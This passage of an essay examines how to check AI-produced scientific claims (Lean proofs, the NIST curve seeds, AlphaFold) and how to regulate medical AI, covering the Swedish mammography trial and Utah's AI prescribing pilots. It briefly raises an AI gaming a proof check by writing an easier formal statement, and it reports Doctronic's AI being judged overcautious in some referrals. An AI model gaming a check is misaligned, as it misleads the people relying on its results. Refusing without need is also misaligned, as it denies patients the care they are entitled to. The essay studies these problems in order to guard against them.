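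For high-risk cases, the Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator. In a trusted environment, someone first writes the statement to be proved. The tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves that statement. An older version of the manual gave proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as examples of high risk, and a later version adds "unaligned AI".

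Comparator can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis wrote a statement that in effect required two primes whose sum, minus the even number, is zero. The primes 3 and 3 meet this requirement for every even number from 6 upwards, so the theorem was trivial, but its proof was valid and passed all six kernel checks.

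Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading a proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced. The paper presenting the result is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick.

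### The local smoothing proof

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a proof for all dimensions on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and made both public. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle.

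An analyst who only wants to know whether Sogge's conjecture is true can read the Lean statement, confirm that its definitions match the ones in her field, and run the checker on her own computer. She can do this without first reading the written proof or knowing how the model works, how often it fails, or what OpenAI stood to gain.

Learning why the conjecture is true will take longer. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Mathematicians already sometimes accept a proof as correct before they understand it. OpenAI solved a problem in quantum computing that had occupied Henry Yuen since 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but said he would need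 some time to digest it.

A Lean check verifies the formal proof but not the paper that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the translation, even if the system has replaced a faulty argument with one that works. The theorem can therefore be true while the paper contains a mistake, and a student who learns the method from the paper may learn the mistake too.

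The check may also cover only part of what a paper states. OpenAI's six papers of December 2026 on four-dimensional spheres include a theorem that there are infinitely many "exotic" ones. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes a single example. One is enough to disprove the conjecture in question, but readers need other evidence for the infinite family.

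Many AI proofs still have no formal version. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) puts the share with Lean code at about 45%. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues". Three of the roughly 400 unformalised papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 more proofs that needed repairs. The retraction rate is low, but it can only rise as people read more of these papers.

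### Results that a person can reproduce

Most scientific claims aren't theorems, but a competent person can still reproduce some of them in an afternoon. One example involves the elliptic curves behind many digital signatures. An American standard from 2000 derives each curve from a "seed", a string of 20 bytes. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to produce curves it could secretly break. Valsorda, who noted that signatures using these curves secure much of the web, offered a bounty for an explanation of where the seeds came from.

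The best testimony about the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from well-placed people. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the story that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, perhaps one about giving him and a colleague a raise. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's model Claude without mentioning this story. Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds had come from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

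Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, could check this himself rather than trust the claim. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), he explains that he wrote his own program to repeat the procedure. When the program starts drand48 with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and cuts the output into 20-byte pieces, the 1,842nd piece is the published seed of P-256, one of the most important of the curves. Other starting times produce the other seeds in the same way.

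Coincidence can't explain the match. A 20-byte seed has 2^160 possible values. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so even trying 10,000 pieces with each second gives a searcher only about 2^39 candidates. The chance that any of them equals a given seed is about 1 in 2^121. Given those odds, Claude's reliability, Anthropic's interests and Solinas's recollection don't affect whether to accept the match.

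Valsorda argues separately that the NSA had little room to rig the curves. Even if the agency could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 usable candidates, it had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom, while the technique that had worried people relied on 70 bits. He also admits that the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and that nobody knows why the agency dropped the rest. This gap doesn't weaken the match, but readers who want to rule out every kind of tampering have to follow his reasoning as well as his program.

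Some results take an expert to verify. The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the set of links with the smallest total length that connects a whole network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm for it whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. In a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

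A computer can quickly confirm that a particular tree has the lowest total weight, but trial runs cannot show that the algorithm is fast on every network. That requires a proof, and someone has to work through it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) similarly says of ten research-level problems that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Following a proof is still far easier than finding one, at least for the few people who know the field. Everyone else now relies on Khanna, Putterman and Song, whose records and reputations matter as Astra's would have if nobody had checked. In May 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders similar help by releasing comments from several experts with its solution to an 80-year-old geometry problem, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

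### Predictions that need an experiment

Neither approach works when the only way to check a claim is to measure something new. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Confirming a shape by experiment can take months or years, and for some proteins every attempt has failed.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in its prediction a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances around it would match an experimental structure. DeepMind treats scores above 90 as very high confidence. A score below 50 often means that the amino acid is in a part of the protein that has no fixed shape.

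*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with experimental data. Where AlphaFold's confidence score was above 90, the median error was 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of a carbon-carbon bond, but 10% of positions were off by more than 2 ångströms. Where the score was below 70, the median error was 3.5 ångströms and 77% of positions were off by more than 2 ångströms.

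The score separates good parts from bad ones well, so a biologist who wants the general shape of a high-scoring region can usually rely on it. A chemist who wants a drug to fit a pocket needs more accuracy. If ten amino acids line the pocket, all with scores above 90, and each has an independent 90% chance of being within 2 ångströms, the chance that all ten are is 0.9^10, or 35%. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true chance higher, but skipping the experiment would still be unwise.

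Later work found that AlphaFold's confidence scores can mislead, for example on proteins that switch between two shapes. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, found that AlphaFold captured only one of seven confirmed switchers outside its training data, and that AlphaFold 2's confidence scores favoured other predicted structures over the experimentally confirmed alternative shapes. This is another example of distribution shift. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but its developers warned that it can predict structure in regions that have none, usually with low confidence scores.

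When scientists cannot easily check a claim, they have to consider all the evidence about its source's reliability. The best evidence is a record of predictions made before the experiments that tested them. Since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest have collected predictions of protein structures before laboratories publish the real ones, and AlphaFold's success there in 2020 persuaded many biologists to use it. Such a record supports belief in new predictions about similar proteins. It gives much less support to a claim that no experiment will test for decades, such as how an ecosystem will respond to a warmer climate, because the closest testable claims may not be very similar.

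### Journals, arXiv and the queue for checking

Scientific institutions have so far mostly regulated who is responsible for a claim. *Nature* ruled in January 2023 that no language model could be an author, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted the same rule in May. The committee reasons that a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and take responsibility for everything in the paper, including anything AI wrote.

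The rule tells readers whom to question, but it doesn't make the paper right. The spanning-tree paper's three authors easily qualify if authorship is a promise to answer for the contents, because they checked the proof and AI couldn't have made that promise. The rule fits the paper awkwardly if authorship is a claim to have had the ideas. Journals could separate the two by asking authors to state both who answers for the paper and where its main ideas came from.

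arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before review, has had to deal with quantity. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it announced that from 1 October each submitter could post at most two papers a month, as a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers with narrow subjects. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions nevertheless rose to 42,152 in October.

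A cap of two papers a month ignores quality, so it delays someone with three carefully checked results but not someone with two careless ones. It also doesn't apply to work posted elsewhere. OpenAI released 722 papers in one day on the code-sharing site GitHub, which a single submitter would need 30 years to post under the cap. The cap is defensible as an emergency measure because moderators' time is limited, but letting checked papers through faster would make more sense.

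The same shortage shows up in laboratories. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The figures are scientists' own estimates, but they fit what one would expect if AI speeds up producing ideas more than running experiments. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a report on more than 1,800 scientists' use of ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas.

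### Disclosure, checking and signing

What scientists should disclose depends on how readers can check the claim. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that OpenAI's October release left out the procedure and the failure rate. Leech and colleagues supply some of this information, reporting that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them. Neither omission affects whether to believe a theorem with a sound Lean proof, since the proof is valid however many attempts came before it. The omissions matter a great deal for the unformalised papers, whose readers want to know how many of the model's other convincing proofs turned out to be wrong and how OpenAI chose which to release.

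A good disclosure for a formal proof would therefore be short, giving the exact statement, any extra axioms, the versions of the checkers, and a list of the paper's claims that the formal proof doesn't cover. For a computation like the seeds, the disclosure needs to include the procedure and its inputs. A prediction such as a protein structure needs the fullest account, including the system's version, its confidence, its results on similar cases and the number of other predictions its makers tried and dropped.

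The person or system that produced a claim shouldn't be the only one to choose the test for it. An AI system that writes both a theorem's statement and its proof can pass by proving an easier theorem than the one intended, as Karazoupis did on purpose. Xena lists tests to run before relying on AI-written Lean code, and noted in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's October results. Comparator makes some of these checks routine, but somebody who knows the field still has to write or read the theorem's statement. In laboratory work, the equivalent is to decide in advance which measurement would count against the prediction.

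Authors who sign a paper should then state what each of them has checked. The physicists in Hardwig's example signed a paper that none of them could have defended in full, so partial knowledge among authors is not new. One signatory of an AI-generated proof might vouch that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, and another that the written argument is sound. This would help readers more than a general assurance that the authors take responsibility. A scientist who has checked nothing can still circulate an AI system's claim, as long as she labels it as unchecked and doesn't sign it as a finding.

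### Whether checking forfeits the gain

Even if people have to check everything AI produces, using AI saves them work wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Nobody had found the origin of the seeds in more than two decades, but Valsorda needed only a short program to confirm it.

In mathematics, checking is also becoming much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. The same article describes Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. He announced it in 2013, but the argument grew to more than 500 pages and was formally verified only in November 2026.

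The critic has a better case about experiments, which AI hasn't made cheap to the same degree. Even there, scientists don't have to check everything. Checking a claim is worthwhile when

cost of the check < chance that the claim is wrong × cost of acting on it if it is wrong

assuming that the check catches every error. Suppose a laboratory gets 1,000 AI-generated claims a year, a check takes 3 hours, and acting on a wrong claim wastes 100 hours. Checking pays if more than 3% of the claims are wrong. To find out, the laboratory can check 100 of them at random. If it finds no errors, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%, so it can reasonably let the other 900 through, having spent 300 hours instead of 3,000. It should make exceptions for unusual claims, which the sample may hardly have covered.

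Checking a claim is worth more when many people rely on it. If 50 laboratories would each waste 100 hours on a false claim, the same 3-hour check is worthwhile even if the chance of error is only 0.06%. One laboratory can do the check and publish the result for the others to use, so journals and funders have good reason to pay for it. It makes sense to start with the claims that other results depend on. OpenAI's October proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depended on two other new results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues noted at the time that nobody had confirmed them. A mathematician with a free week would have done more good by checking those two results than by starting with the famous proof.

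Even before AI, scientists did not check everything. Quanta Magazine reports that when the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, and mathematicians had relied on the theorem for years without harm. But an AI system with the same error rate as those papers' human authors and a hundred times their output would leave a hundred times as many errors for others to find.

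## Norms for AI claims in medicine

A laboratory that acts on a false claim from an AI system mostly loses time and money, and it can often wait for someone to check the claim first. A doctor whose patient has chest pain may have only minutes to decide, and if the advice is wrong, the patient suffers. Medicine also has no equivalent of a proof checker, because one patient's outcome rarely shows whether the advice was right.

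Suppose 70% of patients recover on the best treatment for an illness and 50% recover on a poor one. A patient who is 90% sure that an AI system recommended the best treatment should be 93% sure if she recovers, and still 84% sure if she doesn't. Researchers who wanted an 80% chance of telling the two treatments apart would need about 90 patients on each.

Diagnoses are often easier to check, but doctors mostly check the alarming ones. They biopsy the moles that worry them, so they discover a false alarm within days, but a melanoma that both an AI classifier and a dermatologist judged benign may go undetected for years. In most cases, then, doctors and patients can't check a claim before acting on it and have to rely on evidence about the system, the best of which comes from randomised trials.

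### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. After a few exclusions, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The trial's main results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

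The AI program gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports the detection rates below and a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
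|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. ecancer reported that AI screening cuts later diagnoses by 12%, which is more than the trial established. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and it narrowly did so.

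The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. For every 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found about 140 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only about 21. On these figures, most of the extra cancers wouldn't have been noticed before the next screening, though finding them early may still have helped those women. It is reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

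The women screened with AI also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died.

### What a trial shows that a test score can't

Programs that read mammograms had good test scores long before this trial. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine sets of old scans. It also cites a review in which AI did clearly better than radiologists in such studies, but about as well as radiologists' original readings from real screening. Radiologists may read less carefully, or differently, when no patient depends on the result.

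For an earlier study, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran an AI program on the previous scans of 429 women who had later had interval cancers. This can show whether the program marks cancers that radiologists missed, but not how many healthy women it would wrongly flag, because all the women had cancer. Even a correct mark helps only if a radiologist believes it and calls the woman back.

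The MASAI trial tested everything from the scan to the diagnosis, so if radiologists had over-relied on low scores, as doctors sometimes do with AI advice, the results would have shown more missed cancers. Because the women were assigned at random, any differences between the groups must come from how the scans were read or from chance. The researchers followed the women for years instead of asking a panel of experts which scans showed cancer.

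The MASAI trial doesn't prove that the program reads mammograms better than a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Its results apply to the workflow it tested, so a hospital that let the program clear low-scoring scans by itself couldn't cite MASAI in support. In a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection rose by only about 4%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools three such studies but advises readers not to use the pooled figure, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

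### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has let AI systems prescribe before anyone has run a comparable trial. In January 2026 the state allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions using AI. In October a second company, Nolla Health, began issuing new acne prescriptions with AI.

Nolla's app is for adults with mild to moderate acne. A patient answers questions about her health and scans her face from five angles, and the AI can then prescribe from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients who have severe acne or need other drugs go to a clinician.

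ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the three stages of doctor review in Nolla's program. Two doctors must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, doctors review a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

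Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. It checks the patient's identity and current prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and sends complicated cases to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Doctors then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure things such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. Nolla's targets are an improvement on this.

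Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April calling for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension, and complained that they had learned of the pilot late. The state refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It added that doctors would move to checking renewals afterwards, and later to checking a random sample, only if the AI proved safe at each stage. Neither the agreement nor the reply specified what results would count as safe enough.

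### What error rates the pilots could reveal

If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3/n rule. The table shows the chance of observing no serious harm in each pilot if the true rate were one in 200 or one in 1,000, assuming that doctors hear about every case.

| Patients | Highest rate compatible with no events | Chance of no events if 1 in 200 are harmed | Chance of no events if 1 in 1,000 are harmed |
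|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 61% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% | 29% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% | 0.2% | 29% |

Acne creams seldom cause serious harm, so even a careless prescriber would probably treat 100 patients without causing any. The first stage may also last only four weeks, while many topical acne treatments take two or three months to show their full effect. The AI could therefore start prescribing alone before anyone knows whether its first patients got better.

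The 95% agreement target is a better measure of quality, but 100 patients is a small sample for this purpose too. A system that doctors would agree with only 90% of the time in the long run has a 6% chance of reaching the target by luck, and at 93% the chance is 29%. The target would also be more useful if it separated trivial disagreements from dangerous ones.

In the last stage, the sample may be too small to reveal a change quickly. Suppose the app treats 1,000 patients a month and 1% of its prescriptions are wrong. A 10% sample would contain one of the ten errors on average, and none about 35% of the time. If an update tripled the error rate, the sample would contain about three errors, but three or more would also appear in 7% of months without any change. Reviewers would probably need several months to be sure the rate had risen.

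Doctronic's first phase covers 250 patients and about 190 drugs, so the evidence for each drug comes from little more than one patient on average. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the requirement as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be a much better test, but the agreement requires 250 patients in all.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and in total at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommendations. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

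That is a sensible comparison, since no system could agree with every doctor when doctors disagree. But the reviewers judged each case from what the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the reviewer might never learn of it and approve the same mistake. An independent doctor who questioned a random sample of the patients from scratch would catch these omissions. Access to patients' health records would also help, and the slides list better use of records among the pilot's improvements.

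In the other 28% of cases, the AI didn't recommend renewal, and doctors thought it was overcautious in 31% of the cases it referred for medical reasons. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but it might also approve some renewals the AI had been right to stop. The 91% figure would then apply to an earlier version of the system.

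### How regulators authorise AI devices

Utah's agreements waive some state licensing rules but leave federal law in force. Under that law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including most software whose maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease.

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Another route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. In January 2024 the FDA used it to authorise DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors who aren't dermatologists decide which suspicious spots to refer. The riskiest devices need the strongest evidence, usually from clinical studies. For most of the others, the FDA doesn't require a randomised trial, so it can authorise a device for a stated use after reviewing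 the maker's evidence, even if no one has shown that patients do better.

A maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before changing an authorised program in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without a new application.

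Such plans are a reasonable compromise between freezing a program and letting its maker change it at will, but the FDA approves the test for new versions, not each version itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* shows why hospitals should still look at the details. It compared two versions of an FDA-cleared mammography program, 1.7, which was used in the Swedish trial, and the newer 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5%, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7), but not to more of the interval cancers, which radiologists hadn't found at screening (44.5%, compared with 45.0%).

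The newer version therefore seems better at recognising cancers that radiologists already catch, but no better at recognising the ones they miss. It would probably do at least as well as the old version in the Swedish workflow, but no trial has shown this.

General chatbots mostly fall outside this system. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on its maker's stated purpose, so a company that offers a chatbot for general information can usually avoid device regulation, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. American law also exempts some software that advises doctors, provided it doesn't analyse medical images and the doctor can review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA further relaxed its policy on such software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, and it doesn't seem to cover an app that prescribes after scanning a patient's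 face.

A narrow skin classifier needs authorisation before its maker can sell it for diagnosing moles, but a chatbot that answers the same question from the same photograph may need none. Patients therefore can't assume that a regulator has checked a chatbot's accuracy just because it is available. Utah's pilots don't justify that assumption either, because the state says in both agreements that it isn't endorsing the technology.

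*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. Under a similar idea in the state's slides, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would then monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would continue enforcing standards afterwards. This would suit AI prescribers better than a one-off approval because it would produce a supervised track record, which an exam can't supply.

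### What hospitals should check

A hospital needs its own evidence, even about an authorised device, because a program can do much worse there than in its maker's tests, as the first Epic sepsis model did. The safest way to collect this evidence is to run the program silently. Staff treat patients as usual without seeing its output, and the hospital later compares that output with what happened to the patients.

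Measuring a program's sensitivity takes longer when the disease is rare. If 5% of the moles checked are melanomas, a hospital needs to check about 1,000 moles to see 50 melanomas. If the program catches 45 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could be from 78% to 97%. Small hospitals could pool their cases, as long as their patients and equipment are similar. Hospitals also have to follow up some of the patients the program cleared, or they won't count the melanomas that everyone missed.

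Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on the output. If an alarm leads a doctor to treat an infection before it turns into sepsis, the records will show an alarm without sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. A hospital can partly address this by also tracking the outcomes that matter most, such as deaths and days in intensive care, and by introducing the program on different wards at different times so that it can compare wards that have the program with wards that don't yet.

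Before buying a program, a hospital should get the maker to agree to announce every update in advance and to let the hospital keep the old version until it has rerun its tests. The hospital should also decide beforehand what result would make it switch the program off, because otherwise staff who have come to depend on the program will find reasons to excuse poor results.

### Who pays for mistakes

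Someone must also be responsible for the errors that remain. In American malpractice cases, courts usually ask whether a doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. A doctor who follows an unusual AI recommendation that turns out to be wrong therefore risks liability, while one who ignores a correct recommendation and gives the customary treatment is fairly safe. This encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which loses much of the benefit of a system that outperforms them. The incentive should weaken as hospitals adopt validated systems and using them becomes part of ordinary care.

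In the Doctronic pilot, Utah has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI issued, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. It would be unfair to punish doctors for decisions they didn't make. But pharmacists can normally infer from a doctor's name on a prescription that a doctor has judged it suitable, and they won't be able to once doctors review the AI's renewals only occasionally. The agreement sensibly requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that the renewal came from an AI system.

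Patients harmed by either company can still sue it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, also bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. This gives Nolla a financial reason to prescribe carefully.

The right to sue is of limited use because the patient has to show that the mistake caused her harm, and one outcome seldom proves that. The European Union has tried to address this in its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a claim too difficult to prove, the directive lets a court presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, provided the patient shows this is likely.

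### What patients should be told

Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point. These are useful rights, but Doctronic doesn't have to tell patients how often doctors have disagreed with the system, or whether a doctor will review a patient's renewal before she takes the drug.

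A patient most needs to know facts that could change what she does. She should know if the classifier cleared her mole and no doctor has looked at it, because she might ask for a second opinion or watch the mole more closely. She should also know if the classifier and her dermatologist disagreed. She has less need to know that software sorted her scan if a radiologist then read it as part of a tested workflow, though a clinic should have no reason to hide it.

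Clinics should report a program's accuracy as counts of people, not as sensitivity and specificity percentages. A clinic using the program that caught 90% of melanomas and cleared 80% of harmless moles could write in a leaflet, "Of every 765 people the program clears, about 5 have melanoma." The clinic should also explain what kinds of patient the figures come from and which changes in the mole mean the patient should return.

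### The case against waiting

Asking for all this evidence can harm patients by delaying diagnoses. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. A country that screens a million women a year and waits two years for more results would find about 2,800 cancers later than it could have. Some of these would be harmless and others would still be found in time, but some would probably be found too late.

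The argument is stronger where patients can't see a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. For such a patient, it is fairer to compare the system with the care they would otherwise get than with a careful doctor who has an hour to spare. The proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly judges the pilot against how prescriptions are usually renewed.

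Medical AI should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get. If no doctor is available, even a system that makes more mistakes than doctors may be better than nothing. Rules that demand perfection from AI but accept long waits do not account for the harms that AI could prevent.

But the argument assumes that the system does more good than harm, which has to be shown with evidence. About three months into the pilot, the state wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status report that it had heard of no serious safety incidents but didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The argument also applies only to patients who would otherwise go without care. If most of Doctronic's users have a doctor who would have renewed the prescription the next day, the benefit to them is convenience, which fewer errors would outweigh.

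A staged rollout avoids much of the dilemma. During Doctronic's first phase, patients could already request a prescription renewal at any hour, and a doctor still checked it. How long to delay out of caution should depend on what patients lose by waiting. Acne patients lose very little from a few extra months of full review. Patients in a region with no radiologists lose much more, so the region might reasonably adopt a screening program on weaker evidence, provided that it records the results from the first day.

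### Norms for clinicians and patients

The same reasoning applies to single decisions. If failing to treat a sick patient is 50 times as bad as treating a healthy one, a doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. So when a chatbot suggests meningitis in a feverish patient, the doctor should investigate at once, even if nobody has measured the chatbot's accuracy. She should need much better evidence before skipping a lumbar puncture on the same chatbot's advice.

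When a trial has tested a workflow, clinicians should follow it as tested. A radiologist who starts skimming the scans that the program scores low is no longer following the workflow tested in Sweden. When clinicians depart from a system's advice, they should record any information they had that the system lacked, so that the hospital can later check whether departing from the advice helped patients.

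A doctor can take ideas for further tests from a system, such as MAI-DxO, that has done well only in simulations. But she shouldn't sign off on a conclusion that she had neither the time nor the information to assess. If a hospital wants her to approve 200 prescription renewals an hour, it should say openly that the AI is making the decisions.

Patients can ask whether anyone has tested the system on people like them and whether a person has checked the answer, even though they can't run trials or audit updates themselves. Advice to see a doctor is worth following even from a chatbot with no known record, because a mistaken warning usually leads only to an unnecessary appointment. A patient can die from following mistaken advice to stay at home, so that advice needs much better support.

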